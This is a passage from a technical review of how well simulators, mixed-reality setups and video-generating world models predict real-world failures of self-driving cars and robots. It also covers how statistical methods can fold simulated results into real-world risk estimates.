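The easy scene had two obstacles on straight sections of track. The harder scene, in the same room, had one obstacle on a turn and another immediately after it. A third scene used a different track in a room new to the end-to-end system. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

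| Scene and system | Physical | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
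| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

In the harder scene, software-in-the-loop testing wrongly indicated that the end-to-end system would fail and that the modular one would not. A developer who used it to choose between them would have picked the wrong system.

The simulator had overstated the end-to-end system's failures in the harder scene, but it understated them in the new room. The physical car failed every run there, on average after 37% of the lap, while the simulated car completed every run. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator's fixed visuals lacked the changes in appearance that disrupted the network in the real room. A single adjustment to the simulated results would not have corrected both errors. A developer who learned from the harder scene to discount simulated failures would have been no better prepared for the new room.

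These counts are small, so some of the differences could be due to chance. If the physical car and the simulator had the same true failure rate, four failures in 16 runs would all occur on the same platform about 8% of the time. For three failures in six runs, as in the new room, the figure is 10%. The false alarm about the end-to-end system is much harder to explain by chance, since five failures in ten runs would all occur on the same platform less than 1% of the time.

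#### Tracing the modular system's failures

To find out why the modular system failed on the physical car, the researchers bypassed its perception by giving the planner the exact positions of the obstacles, which the system normally finds with its depth sensor. They ran this test in the harder scene, eight times on the physical car and eight times in the simulator.

The system then completed all 16 runs. The planner and the steering could therefore handle the scene on the physical car if they knew where the obstacles were, so the failures came from perception. The researchers add that the real sensor detected the obstacles late. The simulator had shown no failures because its sensor supplied cleaner data.

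The experiment also separated the effect of perception from the effect of the car's motion. When the car relied on perception, the simulated and physical paths were up to 1.37 metres apart. When it was given exact obstacle positions, the maximum distance fell to 0.25 metres. Yet in separate tests the simulated car moved quite differently from the real one, turning left with a radius 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. Errors in motion therefore mattered much less than errors in sensing in this scene and at these speeds, though this may not hold for a heavy car braking on a wet road.

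The researchers couldn't run this check on the end-to-end system, because it has no separate perception part to bypass.

#### Why a real vehicle didn't help

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed nearly all of the error in the car's motion because it used a real car. The end-to-end system still failed all five runs in the harder scene, as it had in full simulation. The modular system failed two of eight runs, which is closer to the physical result, but it hit a different obstacle. The problem came from the car's sensor data, which were still simulated. Adding physical hardware brings a test closer to reality only if it replaces the part that causes the error.

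Mixed reality replaced that part, and its failure counts matched the physical ones in every scene. The modular system had two collisions and two lane departures in both setups, and the collisions happened at the same place. But equal counts of 4 in 8 are weak evidence of equal rates, since each is compatible with a true failure rate from 16% to 84%.

Mixed reality succeeded because little in the test was virtual. The camera showed the real room and track, and the computer added only stationary obstacles. The result suggests that a virtual box can stand in for a real one at close range, but it is weaker evidence about a virtual pedestrian in virtual fog, where the program would have to alter the whole image. Even with simple obstacles, the virtual and real positions matched less closely at greater distances. With two obstacles 40 centimetres away, the virtual and real outlines in the image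 had an overlap score of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match, but at 160 centimetres the score was 0.29.

Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that using a small car, simple scenes and a simulator with limited realism may have widened the gap. They expect the same problems with full-size cars and commercial simulators, though to a different degree.

### The same event in generated, simulated and real video

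Failures found in simulation may transfer differently for newer driving models. A *vision-language-action model* takes in video, describes the scene in words and plans a path. *SSP* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how three such models (OpenEMMA, LLaViDA and Alpamayo-R1) responded to the same dangerous event in three kinds of video.

The team picked two events from computer-generated accident videos: a vehicle cutting into the lane, and a pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road. It rebuilt each event in the CARLA simulator and then staged it with real vehicles and targets on a closed proving ground. A version counted as a match only if it kept the road layout, the role of each road user, their relative motion, the type of conflict and the order in which they passed. Speed, timing and appearance could differ.

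One measure was whether the model responded to the danger, meaning that its planned path slowed or stopped at two successive moments after the risk became visible. Three models and two events give six pairs of simulated and physical results, and only two pairs agreed. In three pairs, the model responded to the physical video but not to the simulated one, so the simulated failure was a false alarm. In the remaining pair, Alpamayo-R1 responded to the simulated cut-in but not to the physical one. Results on the generated videos agreed with those on the physical videos in only one of six pairs.

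The top-scoring model also differed between the simulated and physical videos. Feng and colleagues combine several measures into an overall score and publish its components for each video. When the score is calculated from those components, Alpamayo-R1 ranks first on the simulated videos of both events, while OpenEMMA ranks first on the physical videos.

Neither simulated nor physical video was consistently easier for the models. Averaged over the models, scores for the cut-in were higher in simulation than on the physical vehicle (0.340 against 0.275), but scores for the crossing were lower (0.243 against 0.374). Feng and colleagues suggest that a cut-in is easy to recognise from clean lane markings and steady motion, which a simulator supplies, while recognising a crossing depends more on the texture and movement of a small figure. They did not test this interpretation.

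The study measures less than a driving test would, because the models only watched recorded video and their decisions had no effect on what happened next. There is only one video per event and domain, so some of the differences may come from the particular recording. The models also performed poorly throughout. In 16 of the 18 combinations of model, event and domain, the model never got the object, its position and its movement right together. The verdicts of such weak models may change for reasons that have little to do with simulation.

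### When two simulators disagree

Test results can also depend on the simulator, as *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* showed by comparing PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Stocco and colleagues point out that the study had no physical car for checking which simulator was right. The 2026 review of the reality gap by Lambertenghi and colleagues cites further work in which simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system and also differed from reality.

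Stocco and colleagues suggest testing in several simulators with different weaknesses. How much this helps depends on how often the simulators are wrong in the same situations. Suppose the car passes in each of two simulators in 20% of the situations where the real car would fail. It would pass in both simulators in only 4% of those situations if their errors are independent, but in 20% if their errors always coincide.

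The modular system in the four-setup experiment passed in simulation because the simulated depth data were too clean. It would probably also have passed in a second simulator with equally clean depth data, leaving the developer with no warning. Disagreement between simulators is a good reason to test a scene on the track, but a developer can't skip that test just because the simulators agree.

### What researchers measure and what companies do

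Few studies appear to trace a difference between simulation and reality from the sensor data through to the test verdict. The 2026 review started with 4,195 publications and kept 235 that measured the reality gap or tried to reduce it. Of these, 76% tried to reduce it and 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation, but the reference they compared against could itself be partly simulated.

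The reviewers sorted the measurements into families: sensor data and perception, the behaviour of the driving system, the motion of the vehicle, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 of the 235 studies (26%) used measures from more than one family. A study that measures only how realistic the images look can't show whether better images change the number of crashes. The reviewers point out that even measuring both doesn't establish that one causes the other. Replacing perception with exact obstacle positions does show a causal link for one scene, because the researchers changed one part of the system and the verdict changed.

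Companies appear to treat simulation and physical tests as complements. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries, mostly large vehicle manufacturers. Nearly all described a series of test environments, from models and software to hardware and whole vehicles. They choose an environment based on the function under test and the evidence they need, and return to earlier ones as the software changes.

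One interviewee, a researcher at a vehicle manufacturer in Sweden, said physical tests are still needed because software simulation may be enough for some functions but can't reveal hardware failures or delays. The researcher and an engineering manager in Belgium both wanted to move suitable tests into simulation because physical tests are slow, expensive and potentially dangerous. Song and colleagues list simulation fidelity among the problems that limit confidence in test results, along with whether the scenarios are adequate and how to decide when testing is sufficient.

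The interviews are consistent with the experiments, but they show what practitioners do and think, not how often simulated test results hold on physical vehicles. The researchers recruited seven of the nine interviewees through their own contacts, so other companies may work differently.

### Which scenes reach the track

All of these experiments leave out scenes that are hard to stage. Fremont and colleagues found two groups of unsafe simulated cases but tested only one, because the track equipment made the other, in which the pedestrian set off late, harder to reproduce. Feng and colleagues chose only events that they could stage safely on their proving ground. The experiments with model cars used stationary obstacles or none.

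Collecting better evidence is practical for a scene that a team can stage. Setting up the pedestrian test took about eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. At that pace, it would take them about two working days to do the 60 failure-free runs needed to show that the car fails at most 5% of the time in one scene. A hundred such scenes, each with its own setup, would take them about 200 working days, and they would have to repeat at least some of the work after major software updates.

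More track time doesn't help with scenes that nobody can stage, and the features that make a scene hard to stage often make it hard to simulate accurately. Examples include dense fog, a crowd that reacts to the car and a truck shedding its load. The gap between simulated and physical results may therefore be larger for these scenes than for the ones researchers have measured, although no experiment here tests this.

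A team could stage part of such a scene by parking a real van on a track, pulling a pedestrian dummy out from behind it on a clear day, and checking how often the real vehicle passes the cases it passed in simulation. That would test the hidden pedestrian, the timing and the braking. The fog would still be simulated, and artificial fog was a poor guide to how perception models perform in real fog.

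## Can video-generating world models supply trustworthy test cases?

A *world model* is a generative model that produces sensor data, usually video, and adjusts it to the vehicle's actions. It offers another way to produce scenes that are hard to stage on a track, such as a truck shedding its load in fog. In robot experiments, the best world models rank control programs in nearly the same order as real trials do. But several of them also show a task succeeding when the same actions fail in reality, which is the most harmful error for a developer who relies on passed tests.

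### How a world model runs a test

World models learn mostly from ordinary video. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) took Veo 2, Google DeepMind's text-to-video diffusion model, and trained it further on recordings of robots matched with the positions of the robots' arms. The resulting model takes a picture of a scene and a sequence of planned arm positions, and generates the video that should follow.

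A test with a world model is a loop:

1. The software under test receives a picture of the scene and chooses an action.
2. The world model generates the next frames from the earlier frames and that action.
3. The software receives the newest frame and chooses again.

For a car, the action is usually a planned path. *HorizonDrive* (2026) feeds this path into the world model along with a map and boxes that mark where other road users should be. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), the driving software plans a new path every 16 generated frames, or about half a second.

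In symbols, the next frame is a random draw

oₜ₊₁ ~ M(o₁ … oₜ, a₁ … aₜ, c),

where M is the world model, the o's are frames, the a's are actions and c is a text instruction or a scene layout. A hand-built simulator such as CARLA also stores the position and speed of every object, moves the objects by equations and only then renders a picture. The formula for the world model has no term for a pedestrian's position. A pedestrian exists in the test only as long as the model keeps drawing one.

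A reconstructed drive is based on real geometry, but it covers only what the sensors recorded. Waymo (2026) argues that such reconstructions break down visually when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, whereas a world model can fill in the missing parts. The generated parts are plausible but are not guaranteed to match the actual street.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo announced its world model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data (distances measured by laser) as well as camera images. Engineers can control it in three ways:

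- With driving actions, they can replay an event and ask whether the car could safely have driven on instead of yielding.
- With the scene layout, they can place other road users and change the roads or traffic lights.
- With text, they can change the weather or the time of day, or request a whole scene.

The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place.

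The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out that Waymo shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo's own post contains only descriptions and sample videos, with no measurement of how the driving software reacts to a generated scene compared with the real one.

Waymo appears to have published no such measurement since. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls closed-loop simulation the most realistic assessment but gives no figures to support this. It also describes the Waymo Critic, a separate AI program that looks for bad driving in simulation and on the road. Waymo writes that without the Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". However, the Critic judges the driving rather than the realism of the simulation, and a car can drive flawlessly around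 a simulated elephant that doesn't move like a real one.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a model that Xiaomi connects to its own driving software, and reports two standard scores for how closely the statistics of generated images and videos resemble those of real ones. These scores measure only appearance. *Beyond the Benchmark* comes closer to what a safety argument needs because it compares driving plans. The simulation's versions of real frames led to almost the same plans as the originals. The planned positions after four seconds differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop agreed on 99.0% of frames.

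That is a good result for ordinary driving, but the remaining 1% could contain the frames that matter most. If one frame in 200 called for an emergency stop, the software could get every one of those decisions wrong and still agree on more than 99% of frames. The comparison also needs a real frame to start from, so it can't cover the parts of a test after the car has left its recorded path. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes how, in those parts, the driving software reacts to generated images, the world model builds on its own earlier output, and both move further from anything a car recorded.

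### How well generated results match real ones

The best measurements come from robots that handle objects on a table, because a failed trial does little harm. Choromanski and colleagues compared their Veo-based model with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a Gemini Robotics *policy*, the program that controls the robot. The trials covered five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. Each generated test lasted eight seconds, and people judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded.

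On ordinary scenes, the world model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. But the predicted rates were too low, so this simulator was harder than reality.

The team then made unfamiliar scenes by editing the first image, and recreated those scenes with real objects to check the predictions. The edits added a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or a new object for the robot to handle. For the policy that had done best on ordinary scenes, the world model correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance the least, the cloth more and the new object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. If that figure was calculated from these four conditions alone, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to almost 1.

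The researchers also report the *mean maximum rank violation*, which counts ranking mistakes by how much they matter. For n policies (or, here, conditions) with real success rates R₁ to Rₙ, it is

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|,

where j runs only over those that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of i. If two policies really succeed 80% and 60% of the time, a third succeeds 20% of the time, and the simulator swaps the first two, the result is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.13. The unfamiliar scenes scored 0.06, so any misranked conditions had similar real success rates.

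In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) did a similar test with Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of world models. They trained it on recordings of a surgical robot and compared generated with real results on four needle-and-thread tasks for three policies, each tested both half trained and fully trained. The correlation was 0.718. Here the simulator was easier than reality and overstated success rates by an average of 14 percentage points.

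Papers from 2026 report higher correlations, though under varying conditions. *PlayWorld* (2026) reached 0.88 with 20 real trials per policy. *ProWorld* (2026) reached 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task. In the same comparison, which the ProWorld team ran itself, Cosmos 3 Nano, a newer NVIDIA model, reached 0.67 and the research model Ctrl-World reached 0.33. NVIDIA's robot results in *Cosmos 3* (2026) concern policies trained from the model, so they provide little evidence of how well it tests policies.

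*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest figure, 0.983 for six policies. In that experiment, the world model received the first frame and the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy apparently never had to react to a generated frame. That makes the task easier than a closed-loop test, where one bad frame can lead to a wrong action.

Visual quality is a poor sign of how well a world model works as a tester. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 324,000 generated segments from the entries of more than 100 teams in a public competition and chained them into episodes of about 20 to 30 segments. People scored each episode from 0 to 3, and a distorted video with the right outcome scored higher than a clean one with the wrong outcome. Consistency with the robot's actions over a long episode mattered more than realism over a short one. *MiraBench*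 (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also found that visual quality was a poor guide to whether the video followed the actions, and that larger models did not reliably follow them better.

These robot policies fail often, which limits what a car developer can learn from the correlations. An average error of 14 points is tolerable when choosing between a policy that succeeds 30% of the time and one that succeeds 80%, but it is far too large to distinguish a car that fails in one of 100 encounters from one that fails in one of 1,000.

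### Failures that the model turns into successes

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave world models action sequences that had failed in reality. They first adapted one model, Ctrl-World, to their robot arm using only recordings of successful attempts. For 65 of 71 failed attempts to pick up and place a cup, its predictions looked more like the success than the failure. In one case, the real arm let go of the cup but the generated arm kept holding it.

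The likely cause is the training data. Robot researchers mostly record demonstrations that work, and Yang and colleagues describe the effect as a product of two factors:

p(video | scene, action) ∝ p(video | scene) × (evidence from the action).

As an invented example, suppose 95% of the training videos that start from a similar scene end in success, odds of 19 to 1, and the action favours failure by 4 to 1. The combined odds are still 4.75 to 1 in favour of success, so about 83% of the generated videos would show the robot succeeding.

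Xu and colleagues show that a model may be able to fit its training data without using the action. Let f(x, a) predict success for scene x and action a. If the training data contain only one action π(x) for each scene, the simpler predictor h(x) = f(x, π(x)) fits them exactly as well, although it does not depend on the robot's action. This proves only that such a model is possible. A trained network may still learn about actions from related scenes.

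Yang and colleagues found this bias towards success in all 12 model configurations they tested. Its size is less certain, because the paper's text gives a rate of 62.1% for one model in the pilot study, while the table gives 35.7%.

Adding recorded failures to the training data helps, as three of these projects found.

| Project | Measure | Without failures | With failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zbinden and colleagues | Average overestimate of the success rate | 32.5 points | 14.0 points |
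| *ProWorld* | Predicted success of a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time (from the fitted line) | 26% | 19% |
| Xu and colleagues | Real failures that the model predicted as successes | 27 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

If a policy failed 10% of the time, a simulator with the error rates in the last row would show it failing about 1% of the time before the repair and 7% after, assuming no false alarms. The automatic measure used for that row may overstate the problem. In a check of 15 predictions that one unrepaired model made for failed actions, people judged 8 to show success, compared with 13 under the automatic measure.

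The repair has limits too. In a simulated test, the repaired model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful runs, up from 31% before the repair, and a repair made with cups did not clearly carry over to cubes. The repair also requires real failures. Xu and colleagues got theirs by altering successful actions and having the arm carry them out, which led to some dropped cups. A car developer can't collect crashes that way, except with dummies on a track.

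All this evidence concerns robots, but recorded drives are at least as skewed toward safe outcomes, since almost none of them show a car hitting a pedestrian. A driving world model with the same bias might show the pedestrian stepping back when the car brakes too late, and the car would pass a test it should have failed.

### Vanishing objects and missing answers

Yang and colleagues show objects that change shape, disappear or fall in ways that defy gravity. Choromanski and colleagues show an object that appears from nowhere while the gripper is touching another one. In *ProWorld*'s comparison of several models, objects disappear after about 20 seconds of interaction.

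If a world model dropped the pedestrian behind the van from the scene, the error would be hard to notice. While the van hides the pedestrian, nothing in the current frame shows that anyone is there. A conventional simulator keeps moving the hidden pedestrian, but a world model has to infer from earlier frames that someone should emerge. If nobody does, the video still looks normal, and the car passes a test that no longer contains the hazard.

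Generated data for different sensors can also agree and still be wrong. Real cars carry several kinds of sensor so that one can catch what another misses. If a single world model produces both the camera image and the lidar data, it may leave a pedestrian out of both, and a consistency check between them wouldn't detect the error. Waymo also doesn't mention radar in its announcement, though its August article credited radar with seeing through fog. A test of the foggy street without radar data would leave out part of what the real car relies on.

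Someone also has to decide whether the car passed the test. A hand-built simulator can compare exact positions, although the rules for doing so can be faulty. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes a rule that passed a robot on a bottle-shaking task because it had lifted the bottle by 3 centimetres, even though it hadn't shaken it. Engineers can correct such a rule because the simulator records the true positions, but with a generated video they have only the images to check.

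Automatic judges can interpret videos well. The classifier that Zbinden and colleagues trained agreed with people about as closely as two people agreed with each other. But in *RoboWorld* (2026), the language model GPT-4o sometimes gave high scores to videos in which the scene had hardly changed. Even a perfect judge can establish only what happens in the video. It can't establish that the real run would have ended the same way, a property that *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour, calls *outcome preservation*.

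Tying the model to measured facts may help. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), adding physical-state information to the training raised the average correlation with real success from 0.602 to 0.885 over four tasks. A driving engineer who controls the layout can at least check whether the model drew a pedestrian where one was supposed to be.

### Shared blind spots

Critics can object that testing with a world model is circular if the world model and the driving software learned from similar data. According to Waymo, most simulation models in the industry learn only from on-road data their own company collected. If that data never includes a person lying in the road, the software may fail to recognise one, and the world model may generate something more familiar instead. The software would then pass a test meant to reveal that failure.

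How much this matters depends on how often the software fails in the same situations that the world model makes easier. Suppose the software fails in 5% of all types of situation, and the world model turns 5% of all types into something easier. The world model hides only one in 20 of the software's failures if the two sets are unrelated, but all of them if the sets coincide. It is right about 95% of situations either way, so its average accuracy can't be used to tell which case applies. None of the experiments above measured the overlap.

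Waymo answers that Genie 3 learned from a large, varied collection of videos and can therefore depict things its fleet has never encountered. This is a good answer for appearance, since many videos show what elephants look like. It is weaker for lidar, which online videos don't contain and Waymo added through its own further training, and for behaviour, because few videos show how an elephant reacts to an approaching robotaxi. If developers also base the driving software on models trained on similar online videos, the world model and the driving software will again partly overlap in what they have learned.

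The Veo experiment is better evidence against the objection. The policy had never trained on a pink brush, and when told to put the brush in a bowl, the robot in the generated video reached for a more familiar object, a banana. The world model had exposed a gap in the policy's training instead of hiding it. The team also used edited scenes to look for dangerous behaviour. In one, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and in another it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. When the researchers rebuilt the scenes with props, the real robot did the same.

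These cases justify using world models to find faults, but they don't show how many faults the models miss. A developer could estimate that by taking failures recorded on the track and the road, starting the world model a few seconds before each one, and counting how often the same software fails again.

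## How can simulated results enter an estimate of real-world risk?

Deciding whether to release a car requires an estimate of how often it will fail on the road, which a count of failures in simulated tests doesn't provide. *Importance sampling* estimates this rate by simulating dangerous cases more often than they occur, then scaling down each failure to match how often its case occurs on the road (its exposure). *Control variates* and *prediction-powered inference* start from real tests and use simulation to make the estimate more precise. Importance sampling can reduce the number of tests by a factor of thousands, but only if the simulator and the exposure figures are accurate. The methods based on real tests correct for the simulator's errors, but they save far less testing and don't work when real failures are too rare to observe.

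### Drawing dangerous cases more often

Suppose a developer simulates encounters in the proportions in which they occur on the road. If the car's true failure rate is R, the relative error of the estimate after N runs is about 1/√(NR). To bring this error down to ε, the developer needs

N ≈ 1 / (R · ε²).

Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes 100 million simulation runs if scenarios are sampled at random from the real-world distribution. About 100 of those runs end in failure, and the rest provide very little information.

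With importance sampling, the tester draws cases from a different distribution that contains more danger. Let p(x) be the probability of case x on the road and q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. The estimate is

R ≈ (1/N) · Σ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the failed runs only. A case that the tester draws 1,000 times too often therefore counts for a thousandth of a failure.

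Suppose a hidden pedestrian appears in one encounter in 10,000, and the car fails in 1% of those encounters and in no others. These invented figures again give a failure rate of one in a million. If the tester puts a hidden pedestrian in half the runs, each failure has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 contain the pedestrian, and the car fails in about 100 of those. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million, with a relative error of about 10%. This is the same precision as before, with 1/5,000 as many runs.

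The choice of q can also make the estimate miss failures. Suppose the car also fails in one ordinary encounter in 100,000, so that its true failure rate is about 11 per million. The 10,000 ordinary runs have only a 10% chance of containing such a failure. In the other 90% of experiments, the estimate is about 11 times too low and its error range is misleadingly narrow. Statisticians still call the method unbiased, because the remaining 10% of experiments overestimate the rate by enough to make the average right. The method is unbiased only if q gives some chance to every case in which the car can fail.

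### Claimed speed-ups in simulation and on a track

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied importance sampling to two complete driving systems, one steered mainly by lidar and one that also used camera images. They simulated the car under test and five others on about 2 kilometres of Interstate 80 in California. To obtain p, they trained neural networks to imitate the human drivers in public recordings of traffic on that road. They chose the distributions of starting positions, angles and speeds themselves.

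An event counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a set threshold. To find a good q, the researchers used the *cross-entropy method*, which runs a batch of simulations, shifts q towards the most dangerous few, and repeats. The resulting traffic boxed the car in, and the vehicles behind it drove 20% faster.

O'Kelly and colleagues report finding 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as with plain sampling, but the gain in precision was sometimes modest. For the rarest event in the published results for the lidar system, 100,000 plain runs gave an estimate of 20 per million with a standard error of 14 per million. The same number of reweighted runs gave the same estimate with a standard error of 9 per million. Matching that precision would take about 2.5 times as many plain runs. They also claim to be 10P to 300P times faster than real-world testing, where P is the number of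 processors. They did no physical tests, and much of the claimed speed-up comes from running simulations in parallel and faster than real time.

Importance sampling is harder in longer tests because other drivers make more decisions, and a run's weight is the product of p/q over all of them. If the tester changes every decision, the weights become extreme and the estimate becomes unstable. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) showed that a few well-chosen changes to natural traffic are enough.

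Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose those changes. Most of the time, all the simulated vehicles behave as in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network makes one of them more likely to attempt a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a related task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so the researchers used a "dense" version that removes the uneventful moments, more than 99% of the time steps, from the training data.

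They compared how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
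| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving program. It drove on two test tracks in Michigan with only virtual traffic around it, so the experiment included the real car's motion but didn't test whether its sensors would detect a real vehicle cutting in. Nobody could have driven the 25 million natural tests on the track, so the speed-ups for the real car must come from a calculated comparison.

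Feng, Sun and colleagues call their accelerated tests "unbiased", meaning that the tests have the same expected result as their simulation of natural traffic. They checked this against 234 million simulated runs, and the crash rates agreed within the precision of the test. This is good evidence that the reweighting works, but it doesn't show that the simulated natural traffic produces crashes as often as real traffic does.

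The tests also varied only the road layout and the other vehicles' movements. The researchers write that they could add weather by collecting large amounts of natural driving data, but developers lack that data for rare weather such as dense fog.

### Where the exposure figures come from

As in the risk bound, an error in exposure makes the estimate wrong by the same factor. If hidden pedestrians are three times as common as the tester assumed, the estimate is a third of what it should be. Running more simulations narrows the error range around that estimate but doesn't correct it.

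Errors in the traffic model can multiply when a crash requires several unusual actions in a row. If a crash requires five, and the model makes each one 20% less likely than it really is, the crash gets only about a third of its proper weight (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

O'Kelly and colleagues accept that the estimate is meaningful only if testers can estimate p from data. They argue that the method can still find dangerous cases when p is inaccurate. That is true, but finding those cases helps with debugging rather than with estimating risk.

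Traffic recordings contain plenty of data on following distances and lane changes but few crashes, so researchers have turned to crash records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a simulator that gives each simulated driver some probability of temporarily overlooking a vehicle, traffic light or sign. The researchers adjusted these probabilities until the simulated crashes matched Michigan's crash records in frequency, type and location.

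This adjustment assumes that the rate of crashes caused by a given human error is proportional to how often people make that error. A later paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), calls this a "simplifying but necessary assumption". It may fail for crashes that require two errors at once, such as one driver running a red light while another looks away. If two independent errors each become twice as common, crashes that require both become four times as common.

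*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) presents a traffic model that reproduces real crash rates, types and severities. It adds that people may drive differently around an automated car, so even a perfect model of today's traffic might give the wrong p. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds that existing simulations of dangerous events are biased in how drivers behave, how vehicles move and which events occur. It uses real crash records to guide the simulated traffic.

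Crash records are a reasonable source for the mistakes that other drivers make, but not for situations that confuse only the automated car. For example, people rarely crash because of a picture of a pedestrian on a billboard, so the records contain almost no information about how often a car will encounter such a billboard.

### Using simulation to sharpen real tests

With control variates, a developer doesn't have to trust the simulator's failure rate. The developer runs n real tests, simulates the same n situations, and then simulates k further situations from the same mix. If F is the real result of a test and G the simulated one, the estimate is

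average F in the n real tests − β · (average G in the n paired tests − average G in the k extra tests),

where β is a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

Suppose a car brakes hard in 25% of 100 real drives. It brakes hard in 20% of simulations of the same drives and in 15% of 900 further simulated drives. The real drives were probably harder than average, so the developer should lower the 25% figure. With β = 0.8, the estimate is 25% − 0.8 × (20% − 15%) = 21%. If the simulator understated every result by the same amount, the error would cancel, because the estimate uses only the difference between the two simulated averages.

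Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that, with the best β, the variance of the estimate is the variance from the real tests alone multiplied by

1 − r² · k / (n + k),

where r is the correlation between paired real and simulated results. For 100 real tests and 900 extra simulations, the saving depends heavily on r.

| Correlation r | Variance factor | Real tests needed for the same precision without simulation | Reduction in error range |
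|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 − 0.64 × 0.9 = 0.424 | 236 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 1 − 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.919 | 109 | 4% |

Unlimited simulation would raise the 236 only to 278 and the 109 only to 110. Improving a poor simulator helps much more than running it more times.

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tested the method on real drives rebuilt with a neural simulator. They used 138 drives through intersections and 781 extra simulations to estimate the average closest distance to another vehicle. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. By their calculation, a developer without the simulator would have needed 807 real drives to match that precision. But the simulator worked from a recording of each drive, and the measure was an average over driving events rather than a crash rate. Both conditions favoured the method, and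 neither would hold for a corner case that nobody has recorded.

The same paper reports a much less successful test on a four-legged robot. The correlation between the robot's real and simulated errors in following speed commands was 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by less than 1%. The researchers then trained a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training used 50 of the 200 paired tests, and the variance still fell by only 6%.

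Prediction-powered inference is closely related. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used it in a method called SureSim. In its simplest version, the estimate is

average simulated result in the extra tests + average of (real − simulated) in the paired tests.

This is the control-variate formula with β fixed at 1, so a poor simulator can make the estimate worse than using no simulator. If real and simulated results vary equally and extra simulations are unlimited, the variance is 2(1 − r) times that of an estimate from the real results alone. The method therefore helps only if r is above 0.5. The factor is 0.4 for r = 0.8 and 1.4 for r = 0.3.

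Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picks up objects. With 60 paired tests and a correlation of 0.72, it reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For another control program, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%. When they repeated the second experiment with three of the four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and there was no reduction.

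The position they left out was hard in both reality and simulation, and the other three were easier in both. The simulator distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but could not predict which attempts at the easy ones would fail. A driving simulator could have the same weakness. It might correctly show that fog is harder than sunshine, and so correlate highly with real results over all weather, without predicting which encounters in fog the car will fail.

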